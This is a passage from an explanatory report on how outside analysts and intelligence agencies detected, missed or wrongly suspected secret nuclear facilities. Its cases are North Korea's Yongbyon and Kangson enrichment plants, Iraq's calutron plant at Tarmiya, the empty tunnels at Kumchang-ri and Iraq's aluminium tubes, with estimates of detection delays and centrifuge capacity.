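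North Korea's own statements soon provided better evidence. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea expelled an American technical team and the inspectors who had returned under the talks. It announced that it would build a power reactor and make the fuel itself. In June it said it would begin enriching uranium, and on 4 September it told the Security Council that its experiments had succeeded. Few people outside the country accepted this without question.

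By the autumn of 2010 almost everyone agreed that North Korea had some kind of enrichment programme, but estimates of its size varied widely. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* reports Khan's estimate, and Kyodo News' *Satellite image shows suspected N. Korean uranium enrichment facility* (2010) reports ISIS's.

| Who, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A former State Department official, 2005 | Parts for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, possibly up to 7,000 |
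| Kelly, 2006 | "Way over a thousand" centrifuges since about 1998 |
| Khan, 2009 | Perhaps 3,000 or more centrifuges in 2002 |
| ISIS, October 2010 | Able to build a plant with 500 to 1,000 |
| Siegfried Hecker, before his visit | A couple of dozen |

### What Hecker saw on 12 November 2010

Hecker had directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, before moving to Stanford. For his fourth visit to Yongbyon, he asked to see the enrichment technology that North Korea had announced the year before, and he took two Stanford colleagues, John W. Lewis and Robert Carlin.

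About a week before Hecker heard about the plant, staff at Yongbyon had mentioned it to Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy. North Korean diplomats were surprised that Pritchard had been told, and he apparently urged them to let Hecker see the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*.

*A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) is the fullest account of the visit. The hosts took the group to a control room in what looked like a new building at the old fuel factory. Through the windows they saw two long halls full of centrifuges connected by pipes. Hecker thought the control room, with its flat screens and computers, would have suited a modern American plant, whereas the older parts of Yongbyon reminded him of the 1950s. He later realised that he had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused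 workshop for making fuel rods.

The chief engineer answered questions reluctantly, and said that his superiors had ordered him to show the plant. He told the visitors that it had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and could supply 8,000 separative work units a year. The visitors had no time to count, but the number fits what they saw. Each hall was about 50 metres long and held three double rows, so the machines stood six abreast. With 1,000 machines in a hall, each would have had

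50 metres ÷ (1,000 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.3 metres

of the row's length, and Hecker judged them to be about 20 centimetres wide.

The claimed capacity works out at four units per centrifuge. Iran was then getting about one unit from each of its working P-1 machines. The engineer said that the rotors contained iron, which would make them steel and the machines probably P-2s, so the figure is believable. Hecker calculated that the plant could make fuel for the small reactor that North Korea was building nearby. If the operators rearranged the cascades, it could instead make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, or

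40 ÷ 25 = 1.6

of the IAEA's "significant quantities".

The visitors couldn't confirm several important claims. They had only the engineer's word that the centrifuges were running, that the plant was making reactor fuel, and that North Korea had made all the parts itself. Hecker did not believe the last claim. They also did not see the equipment that was supposed to produce the uranium gas. *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021*, a study by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, points out that the hosts called the plant "operational", which need not mean that it was operating. The study estimates that enrichment could have begun gradually in 2012.

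Hecker wrote to the two American envoys for North Korea the next day. In *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit* (Hecker, 2010), which the State Department later released, he called the hall "a remarkable and unexpected sight" and promised to keep it quiet until he had briefed the government. At Beijing airport he told reporters only about the new reactor. The public learned of the centrifuges on 20 November from Hecker's report and from a New York Times story by Sanger (2010).

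### A new roof on an old factory

Commercial satellites had photographed the building throughout its conversion. *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012) found that in a picture from 3 June 2009 it still looked as it had when the inspectors left in April. The 38 North study of archived images dates the first renovation to that summer. Renovation was visible by November 2009, and by September 2010 the building had a bright blue roof about 120 metres long and 15 metres wide.

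None of this showed what was inside. The builders gutted an existing workshop and did the revealing work indoors, so there were no open pits to study as there had been at Natanz. The finished hall covered about 1,800 square metres, roughly 6 percent of the area of either main hall at Natanz. It stood inside a nuclear site that already had guards, roads and equipment for handling uranium, so it needed few additions that would have looked new from above. North Korea had also announced that it would make fuel for a new reactor, which gave it an ordinary reason to renovate a fuel factory.

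North Korea was building the new reactor in the same complex at the same time as the enrichment plant. The chief engineer said that digging for the reactor began on 31 July 2010. Outside analysts spotted the site on satellite images, which were public by 4 November, a little over three months later. A photograph taken on 4 November also shows the enrichment plant's blue roof, but ISIS did not publish it as a picture of an enrichment plant until 21 November, after Hecker had described the building.

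Analysts also expected the plant to be somewhere other than Yongbyon. "We all thought it would be some secret tunnel under a mountain," Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010). A South Korean intelligence official said that Seoul and Washington had a list of three or four suspected enrichment sites and that Yongbyon was not on it. The listed sites were a research institute in Pyongyang, a missile base and a cave complex.

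American intelligence is not known to have identified the hall before Hecker's visit. The New York Times reported that American, South Korean and Chinese officials acknowledged they had missed the plant's assembly. Even on 21 November, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, spoke of an enrichment plant "assuming that's what it is", according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). The National Interest article says that American satellites had revealed a suspect building at Yongbyon, though not its purpose. It gives no source, and even if it is right, the satellites had raised only a first suspicion.

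According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, there was no intelligence failure, because analysts had been predicting a North Korean enrichment programme for a decade. This is a fair defence of their judgement that the programme existed, but not of the failure to find the plant, which North Korea had put in its most closely watched nuclear complex.

North Korea told Hecker that construction began in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, which would make the detection delay about 19 months. If work started only after the June photograph, the delay was about 17 months. The warning margin was zero or slightly negative if the plant started up a few days before Hecker's visit, as his hosts said, but more than a year if it started in 2012. North Korea chose when to reveal the plant, so 19 months is only a minimum for how long such a plant could have stayed secret.

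North Korea seems to have wanted outsiders to see its enrichment plant. The post *North Korea's Mixed Messages* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) argued that to put a new plant at Yongbyon "is to prepare it for exhibition", and noted that the complex also had a new guest house. Hecker thought that North Korea wanted credible witnesses to report that its centrifuges were modern. The planned reactor gave it a peaceful reason for having them.

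### Why there had to be another site

Hecker did not believe that North Korea had started from nothing in April 2009. Iran had needed about 20 years to reach a comparable stage. A country normally builds and runs a few centrifuges, then connects some into a trial cascade, before it fills a hall with 2,000 of them. North Korea could not have done that work at Yongbyon in the time available. It announced successful enrichment experiments in September 2009, only three months after the photograph of the unaltered building. Milonopoulos and colleagues concluded that the experiments must have taken place in an undisclosed pilot plant elsewhere.

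The speed of construction is weaker evidence. Jeffrey Lewis thought that installing 2,000 centrifuges in about a year, at one cascade a month, was quite feasible, but he was referring only to installing machines that already existed. North Korea still needed somewhere to learn to make them, even with Pakistani training and perhaps some experience from the 1980s.

It was less clear how much else North Korea had hidden. It must have had workshops for making centrifuges and at least a small test site. Hecker thought it likely that there was also a second full-size plant, making uranium for bombs, though he doubted that North Korea could expand freely while it still had to smuggle in special steel, bearings and other parts. In February 2011 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that there was "a clear prospect" of other sites, including enrichment plants, according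 to Crail's *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites*. A UN panel reportedly concluded that North Korea must have more enrichment facilities, but China blocked publication of its report.

These judgements all relied on the plant that Hecker had seen and on old purchases, and none of them gave a location for a hidden plant. In Arms Control Wonk's *How Many NORK Enrichment Sites?* (2010), Jeffrey Lewis saw no reason to disagree with Hecker that a hidden plant was highly likely, but he asked where it was.

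## How was North Korea's Kangson plant identified, and why was it disputed?

In 2010 Jeffrey Lewis asked where North Korea's hidden enrichment plant was. In 2018 he proposed that it was a large building at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang and a kilometre from one of the country's main roads. Analysts argued about this for the next six years, because satellites could photograph the building in clear weather but nobody outside North Korea could see inside it.

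American intelligence already knew about the building. A US intelligence source told The Diplomat, an online magazine about Asia, that the United States noticed construction there in 2007 and began to suspect a nuclear purpose in 2010. The main building had looked complete from above since 2003.

### A name without a place

David Albright, whose research group ISIS had studied Natanz, was the first to say publicly, in May 2018, that North Korea might have a secret enrichment plant called Kangsong. He had discussed it with officials from several governments for months and published despite their resistance.

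Albright (2018), in *Revisiting Kangsong*, traced the claim to a defector who had worked near the site, though apparently not in it, and had told South Korea where it was. By about 2016 South Korea had passed the defector's report to its allies without judging whether it was true, and several of them began their own analysis. Albright did not know the exact location. He published the claim because he wanted the public to know about undeclared sites during negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme, and he feared that somebody else would leak it without mentioning the doubts about it.

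On 30 June the Washington Post published a second story, which spelled the name "Kangson" instead of "Kangsong" and, according to Albright, wrongly put the plant underground. The new spelling helped Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute in California. The institute's Gudbergsdottir recounts that they had already looked up places called Kangsong on a map and found that none fitted. But Kangson was the Japanese colonial name for Chollima, a steel town near Pyongyang, and American intelligence still used it.

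The team gathered North Korean footage of Kim Jong Un and his father, Kim Jong Il, touring factories around Chollima, and worked out where each visit took place. One large building never appeared in the footage, although it was behind a wall and clearly important. The team bought high-resolution images of it. A US government source then confirmed to The Diplomat that this was the site American intelligence called Kangson, and the magazine published the location on 13 July.

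The confirmation linked the building to a name in American files, but did not show that the files were right about its purpose. The Diplomat called the building an enrichment plant without qualification, but Lewis told the magazine that his team "can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant".

### What the images showed

The public images document the construction well. In May 2001 the site was farmland. By 20 April 2002 builders were laying the foundations of the main building and had put up four apartment blocks. They had finished the exterior by 28 January 2003, according to 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (December 2020).

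These dates matched North Korea's purchases. Albright reported that governments had seen purchases peak in 2002 and 2003, when North Korea bought enough for about 8,000 to 12,000 P-2 centrifuges. The hall that Siegfried Hecker visited at Yongbyon in 2010 accounted for only a later, smaller peak around 2008, so the earlier purchases suggested at least one other plant.

The main building measured about 50 by 110 metres. Albright compared it with Pakistani plants and calculated that one floor could hold roughly 5,500 to 6,300 P-2 centrifuges. A wall about a kilometre long surrounded the site. Inside it, another barrier separated the main building from the apartment blocks, some of them seven storeys high. Lewis thought scientists and engineers lived in the apartments. Albright agreed that the layout would let the state watch its workers closely, as a secret enrichment plant would require.

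Eight winter images from 2017 and 2018 also suggested that the plant was in use, because snow lay on the neighbouring roofs but not on the main hall. Lewis used the lack of snow in early images to suggest that the plant might have been running by 2003. But 38 North pointed out that snow was already melting in January 2003, when builders were still working on the interior. The warm roof showed that North Korea was heating the building or running machinery in it, which would be true of many factories.

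Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the trucks around the building. The Diplomat suggested that they were bringing in uranium gas and taking away the products. Albright thought there were too many for a working centrifuge plant, which needs few deliveries, and he saw no comparable traffic at Yongbyon. The Diplomat also took a mural and an obelisk on the site as signs of an unpublicised visit by Kim Jong Il, but 38 North replied that North Korean factories and institutes often have such monuments.

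The IAEA examined the site in August 2018 and reported only that its size and features were "not inconsistent" with a centrifuge plant. This was a fair summary, since the images showed a large, guarded, heated building of the right age that could have housed many kinds of military production.

### The case that it was a workshop

Albright had disclosed the name Kangsong, but he was among the first to doubt that the site was an enrichment plant. One government had told him that the building was not consistent with a centrifuge plant. Another had earlier given him four names of supposed enrichment sites, all from defectors, and Kangsong was not among them. He still considered the building a reasonable candidate but thought it was too early to say more.

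The 38 North analysis of 2020 went further and concluded that Kangson was probably not an enrichment plant. Its main objections concerned the building's structure and equipment:

- Two rows of windows suggested an upper floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms, to suppress vibration, and these would be too heavy for an upper storey. Putting centrifuges under a heavy floor would also be risky in an earthquake.
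- The central hall seemed higher than the six metres that P-2 centrifuges need, and had windows in its roof. Both features are common in North Korean machining workshops.
- The analysts could find no air-conditioning units, although centrifuges need a steady temperature. Such units are visible at Yongbyon and at Kahuta, Pakistan's main enrichment plant.
- The site seemed to have no workshops for assembling and repairing centrifuges, and nowhere to treat new machines, clean broken ones or move uranium gas between cylinders. A building added in 2015 and 2016 might have done some of this, but it came more than a decade too late.

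Another objection was that governments watching the site told a UN panel they had seen no uranium cylinders being moved. 38 North estimated that a plant of this size would need 40 to 60 cylinders a year, or about one a week. These governments had better satellites than any outside analyst, so the lack of sightings was harder to dismiss. But The Diplomat had noticed an opening on the western side that looked large enough for trucks, so North Korea could have loaded the cylinders indoors.

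38 North proposed that Kangson made and tested parts for centrifuges. This would explain the high hall, the security and the frequent trucks. North Korea needed such a factory because a few percent of its centrifuges would wear out every year. The analysts accepted that there was probably an enrichment plant outside Yongbyon, but said only an inspection could determine what Kangson was for.

### The photographs that North Korea published

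On 13 September 2024, North Korean state media released five photographs from Kim Jong Un's visit to an enrichment plant, without saying where it was. They were the first public pictures of the country's centrifuges.

Satellites had recently recorded a new annex at Kangson. North Korea began building it along one side of the main building in February and finished its exterior by early April, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), dated 26 August. State media said Kim had also inspected construction work to expand production. Sam Lair, a colleague of Lewis at Middlebury, compared one of the photographs with the annex and found that the outer walls "line up well", according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024).

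At Al Kibar, American analysts had matched photographs of the building's interior and exterior to their satellite images. Lewis and Lair had only a few interior photographs, which North Korea had chosen, and other specialists were not convinced at first. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) distinguished two rooms by their floors, walls and ceilings, and suggested that the larger one might be at Yongbyon.

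Hecker and Robert Carlin, who had seen the Yongbyon hall together in 2010, disagreed. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), they wrote that the layout looked nearly identical but the centrifuges and piping were different. They judged the plant "almost certainly outside Yongbyon" but still described its location at Kangson as disputed. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA who had contributed to the 2020 analysis, also remained doubtful. According to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024), he said that satellite images of the annex under construction showed partitions better suited to offices and storerooms than to centrifuges.

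In January 2025 North Korea published pictures from another visit by Kim. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi said they matched the structure of the Yongbyon plant. In the same statement, The Korea Herald reported, he said the September pictures showed an undeclared enrichment facility "at the Kangson Complex". This was much firmer than the IAEA's earlier wording, "not inconsistent".

The September photographs also weakened one of the objections from 2020, that Kangson had no visible air-conditioning units. Albright had expected to see them because the P-2 centrifuge, unlike some other designs, has no water-cooling pipes around each machine. The photographs showed many thin pipes running to the centrifuges, and Hecker and Carlin thought these pipes were for cooling. If Kangson's centrifuges are water-cooled, the missing units matter much less. But the machines in the photographs may be newer than those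 North Korea first installed, so they are weak evidence of how it cooled the hall in 2003.

No inspector has entered Kangson, and the evidence still depends on matching North Korea's own photographs to a building. But the photographs showed a large enrichment plant that did not look like the one Hecker had seen, and Kangson was the only known site whose size, history and new annex fitted. Together with the American intelligence, this makes a strong case that Kangson is an enrichment plant.

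### Counting the centrifuges

Lewis and Lair (2025) estimated that the main hall at Kangson holds 3,936 centrifuges. They examined the September photographs to work out how the machines were arranged, and arrived at 24 cascades. Each would therefore have

3,936 ÷ 24 = 164 centrifuges,

the same number that Iran used in its cascades at Natanz. Lewis and Lair assumed that each machine supplies about four separative work units a year, as the chief engineer at Yongbyon had told Hecker:

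3,936 × 4 = 15,744 units a year.

They calculated that this would produce 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, almost three times the IAEA's "significant quantity". They applied the same method to the other halls.

| Hall | Completed | Cascades | Centrifuges | Highly enriched uranium, kilograms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 24 | 3,936 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, the hall Hecker saw | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
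| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |

These figures are much less certain than they look. 38 North had used the same September pictures to count about 70 machines in a row, four rows in a section and six sections, which gives about 1,680 in the large hall. Hecker and Carlin warned that all estimates of output would be four times too high if North Korea had been unable to get the special steel for its rotors and had used aluminium instead.

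Even so, the photographs greatly helped analysts. *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, by VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, describes how the photographs changed the group's estimates of North Korea's total stock. The earlier estimate, for the end of 2023, was 280 kilograms to 2.1 tonnes, and the new one, for the end of 2025, was 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes.

If Lewis and Lair are right, some American estimates of Kangson were too high. Albright reported that some intelligence analysts believed it had 12,000 centrifuges, and The Diplomat's source said its output was twice Yongbyon's. By Lewis and Lair's figures, Yongbyon's two halls had 4,592 centrifuges in 2018, more than Kangson had. Albright's own figure of about 6,000 for Kangson would also be too high, because offices and workrooms take up much of the building. Lewis and Lair put the centrifuge hall at about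 2,600 square metres, less than half the floor area he had assumed.

### A second building on the same plan

After Hecker's visit, North Korea expanded the original plant at Yongbyon twice, then started a separate building about 1.8 kilometres to the north, near the laboratory where it extracts plutonium. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* tracks the work through commercial satellite images.

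| Date of image | What it showed |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | A grid of holes in the ground, on both sides of an old building |
| Late January 2025 | Workers have demolished the old building, and the holes are clearly foundations for a single structure |
| 30 March | The frame is up |
| 10 April | A roof covers the central hall |
| 26 May | The exterior is complete |

While the roof was missing, analysts could see the floor plan, a large central hall with offices along the sides and at the ends. Kangson had looked the same in the image from April 2002. The new building measured about 120 by 47 metres, and Kangson about 116 by 47. Lewis and Lair estimated that the new central hall was about 95 metres long, close to the 93 metres of the halls at Kangson, the first two at Yongbyon and the original ones at Kahuta. This suggested that North Korea was still using a plan it had learned from Pakistan.

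On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency was watching a building at Yongbyon with "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". Lewis and Lair had also been watching the building. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found the comparison convincing enough to call it a likely enrichment plant, but in *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025) they also warned against declaring any North Korean site nuclear before outsiders had inspected it.

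Over the following months, North Korea added fuel tanks, a probable standby generator and cooling units to the building. In March 2026 Grossi said that its power supply and cooling were also similar to Kangson's, according to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026). His remark suggests that the IAEA had found cooling equipment at Kangson, which either the analysts had missed in 2020 or North Korea had installed since.

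In early June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un at a newly opened enrichment plant, again without saying where it was. Kim said the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. On 8 June Grossi said the interior was consistent with the new building at Yongbyon (Davenport 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*).

In a report dated 28 August and released in September, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant by comparing the June photographs with satellite images taken during construction, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The photographs indicated centrifuges on both the upper and lower floors, with room for up to 28 cascades. North Korea was evidently willing to put centrifuges on an upper floor despite the risk from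 vibration or earthquakes. This weakened another objection from 2020, because Kangson's two rows of windows were no longer strong evidence against it being an enrichment plant.

Analysts agree on 28 cascades but not on the number of machines. One estimate cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) is about 4,600. A VERTIC analysis, summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, gives 9,184. The whole difference comes from the size of a cascade:

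4,600 ÷ 28 ≈ 164 centrifuges, and 9,184 ÷ 28 = 328 centrifuges.

The second figure is exactly double the first. The engineer at Yongbyon told Hecker in 2010 that 2,000 machines formed six cascades, or about 333 in each. Lewis and Lair divide the same hall into 12 cascades. If the photographs show cascades of the size the engineer described, the higher total is closer to the truth.

The August report also found signs that enrichment had begun in the Kangson annex in January 2026. On 18 November, Grossi announced that North Korea had started to enlarge the original Yongbyon plant again in mid-September and had finished the outside of the extension by late October (AFP, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). NK Pro had already reported the work in September (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026).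 There may be further plants. In March 2026, South Korea's unification minister named Kusong, in the west of North Korea, as an enrichment site, and it has long been under suspicion (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Why the delay fell

The United States took between nine and 16 years to detect Kangson, depending on whether suspicion counts as detection. Construction began in 2001, and American intelligence suspected a nuclear purpose in 2010. The United States must have become more confident by 2017, because a source told The Diplomat that the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of North Korea's bomb material that year included Kangson's output. The public had no strong evidence until the photographs of September 2024, about 23 years after construction began.

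| Building | Construction begins | First known suspicion | Identification | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2001 | 2010 (United States) | Between 2010 and 2017 (United States); September 2024 (public) | 9 to 16 years; about 23 years |
| Kangson, annex | February 2024 | By June 2024 | September 2024, from Lair's match | About 7 months |
| New building at Yongbyon | December 2024 | By June 2025 | June to August 2026 | 18 to 20 months |
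| Latest extension at Yongbyon | Mid-September 2026 | September 2026 | By 18 November 2026 | About 2 months at most |

Lewis thought Kangson might have started up in 2003, and Albright thought North Korea had built the plant by about 2005. Even if the United States was sure of its purpose as soon as it became suspicious, the warning margin was

2003 − 2010 = −7 years,

or minus five with Albright's date. At the new Yongbyon building, the IAEA raised the alarm about a year before North Korea announced the opening, but it identified the plant only at about the time it opened or a few months later. The Kangson annex had a margin of about 16 months, from September 2024 to January 2026, if Heinonen was wrong about the partitions.

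Location explains part of the improvement. The Kangson site was a field near a steel town, and nobody outside the country had a reason to watch it. The new building and the latest extension are inside Yongbyon, and the annex is attached to a building that analysts already suspected. Satellites also photograph these places far more often now. In 2018, Google Earth had no images of Kangson between 2001 and 2009, a gap that covered the whole construction period. At the new Yongbyon building, analysts could see the frame in March 2025 and the roof less than two weeks later.

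Once analysts had seen one enrichment plant of this design, they could recognise another by its floor plan before it had any machines in it. At Kangson they'd had to wait for photographs of the inside. Knowing the design let them suspect the new building after six months, but they became confident only after 18 to 20 months, when North Korea published pictures of the inside. That delay is close to the 19 months for the hall that Hecker saw in 2010, which North Korea also chose to reveal.

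Comparison with known plants can also mislead. In 2020 the 38 North analysts compared Kangson with Yongbyon and Kahuta, and rejected it as an enrichment plant largely because it lacked features that the other two shared. But North Korea had put its centrifuges in a different kind of building, and it could do so again to hide another plant.

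## Which sites were missed, wrongly suspected, or seen without being understood?

Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and the North Korean plants are well known because outsiders eventually worked out what they were. An estimate of the odds of discovery based only on these sites would leave out the plants that outsiders overlooked, the harmless places they mistook for nuclear sites, and the tunnels whose purpose they still don't know.

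### The Iraqi plant that ran on magnets

In the 1980s Iraq chose a way of enriching uranium that most experts considered obsolete. It used calutrons, which American physicists had invented for the Manhattan Project. A calutron fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of U-235 more sharply than that of the heavier U-238, so the two isotopes land in different places. Calutrons need a great deal of electricity and produce little enriched uranium. But Iraq had cheap power to spare, and no export controls covered the equipment, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, who both took part in the 1991 UN inspections.

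Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two reactors but checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Iraq then built a production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, and began an identical one at Ash Sharqat in the north.

Tarmiya was not small or well hidden. A Yugoslav company built it, the main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the site had a 175-megawatt substation. By the National Research Council's figures, a centrifuge plant that makes ten bombs' worth of uranium a year draws about 0.3 megawatts. Tarmiya therefore had

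175 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 580 times

as much power available, to make one or two bombs' worth. Yet when the Gulf War began in January 1991, military analysts had it down only as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. It lacked the air defences and rows of fences that might have marked it as important. Inspectors learned later that Iraq had closed the whole surrounding area to civilians.

Tarmiya came to attention by chance during the war, when an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Allies destroyed Tarmiya and its twin in heavy air raids, still without knowing what either site was for.

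American analysts had ruled out calutrons as inefficient and slow, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Davis and Kay add that experts failed to consider how much modern electronics could improve a 1940s machine. Each finished calutron magnet weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores from Europe as rough castings, to specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops did the precise machining. An analyst who had dismissed calutrons would have had little reason to connect the order with uranium enrichment.

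One outsider, the physicist Gsponer (2001), says in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use calutrons. But he did not write a report on this until 1995, four years after the news broke, so his account shows at most that an outsider could have thought of it.

The secret came out through several channels in the spring and summer of 1991. In May an Iraqi scientist drove up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991). He was probably the electrical engineer who, in Davis and Kay's account, said he had worked on a huge calutron project. Inspectors had just visited Tarmiya and decided it could not have made centrifuges or missiles. The defector's story explained the site's transformers and layout.

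Before the war, Iraq held foreigners at important sites as human shields. According to later accounts, American laboratories found telltale uranium particles on the clothes of some of them after their release. Davis and Kay do not mention this clue, and it did not lead anyone to identify Tarmiya before the bombing.

Images then showed trucks moving large round objects, which looked like magnet parts, from place to place. On 28 June inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound at Al Fallujah. The guards kept them out but let some climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Inspectors drove round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqis shot at them. Iraq admitted to the programme soon afterwards.

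When Tarmiya was bombed, it was running eight of a planned 70 separators and had made about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to only 4 percent on average. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though they were unsure whether all 70 machines would have worked as designed.

The National Research Council counted Iraq among the successes of American intelligence because the war destroyed Iraq's key facilities. That is generous, since the pilots did not know what they were bombing. The discovery depended on Iraq losing the war and having to accept inspections far more intrusive than its safeguards agreement allowed. Iraq had chosen calutrons while it was buying centrifuge parts from several Western countries, yet in 2005 the Council still thought it "highly unlikely" that a state would choose them for a secret plant unless it could not get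 centrifuges.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In North Korea, by contrast, American analysts wrongly suspected an underground site of being a nuclear facility. In 1989, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, in the hills north-west of Yongbyon. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* explains that suspicion grew when the Americans learned that the military crew digging there had also built Yongbyon. The heaps of soil suggested a cavity large enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and the dams and pipes could have been a cooling system.

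The suspicion became public on 17 August 1998, when the New York Times reported that American agencies believed the site was the centre of an effort to revive North Korea's frozen weapons programme. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* put the workforce at 15,000 and said the plant would take two to six years to finish. That November the American envoy Charles Kartman spoke of "compelling evidence" that the site was for nuclear activities, according to CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*.

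Some officials had doubts. FAS noted that building a reactor underground is extremely difficult and that the workers had not even begun to pour foundations. Officials who tracked foreign nuclear programmes at three American agencies had heard nothing about such a project. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department officer, complained in the Korea Times that the press had suddenly begun to portray a country close to famine as an "awesome" nuclear power (Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's "New" Nuclear Site*).

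North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit to Kumchangni but later settled for food aid. In May 1999 fourteen Americans spent three days at the site, measuring and filming all the tunnels of the main complex. *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Rubin, 1999), the State Department's statement, describes almost nothing but bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the team concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly suited to reprocessing.

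North Korea had nine months between the newspaper story and the visit to remove anything incriminating, but it could hardly have turned a half-built reactor hall back into rough tunnels. A second team found the complex still empty and unfinished a year later (Reeker 2000, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*). The complex's purpose is still unclear. NTI repeats a defector's claim that the tunnels carried away fumes from a uranium mill inside another mountain, but this is hard to believe because that mountain is 30 kilometres away.

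In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), a retired CIA analyst, blames faulty reasoning, arguing that people who are certain a secret plant exists somewhere are likely to find one even if it isn't there. He recalls that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Not all of Froscher's colleagues elsewhere in the government shared the DIA's view of Kumchang-ri.

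The agency was largely right about North Korea, which was already shopping for centrifuge technology and started building Kangson in 2001. Its mistake was to treat a good reason for suspecting the country as evidence about one particular mountain. North Korea digs tunnels for many military purposes, often with the same army engineers. Suppose it had 500 large underground sites, one of which held a reactor. If the reactor site had dams, pipes and a trusted building crew, but so did one in 50 of the others, those clues would fit about ten harmless sites as well as the real one. The chance that any one of them held the reactor would be

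1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show how evidence can fit a suspicion perfectly and still leave it probably wrong.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across, and in 2001 the United States arranged for Jordan to stop a shipment. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the tubes were rotors for centrifuges. Most American intelligence agencies accepted this in a joint estimate in October 2002, and the Bush administration made the tubes a central part of its case for war.

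The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau both thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Iraq already made an artillery rocket that used tubes of the same alloy and diameter. The tubes' walls were also about three times too thick for any known rotor design. Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of any use except rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not revived its centrifuge programme after 1991.

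The CIA's analysts had asked whether Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and perhaps it could with enough extra machining. But they also needed to ask which explanation fitted better, and the tubes' dimensions suited the rocket without any extra machining. Iraq's tight specifications seemed excessive for a cheap rocket, so the analysts took them as evidence for centrifuges. The inspectors found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets fly straighter.

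Iraq's history made the mistake easier. According to Davis and Kay, before 1991 Iraq had bought 300 tons of aluminium tube for the outer casings of centrifuges and another 84 tons for their pumps. But it had obtained special steel and carbon fibre for the rotors, so returning to aluminium would have been a step backwards. Analysts who remembered how much Iraq had hidden before the Gulf War also had reason to fear missing something again. In the same year they were suspicious of North Korea's aluminium tubes and were right that it had an enrichment programme. Froscher recalls that a presidential commission set up after the failed Iraq estimate concluded that the United States knew "disturbingly little" about many of its adversaries' weapons programmes.

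### Libya and the cargo of the BBC China

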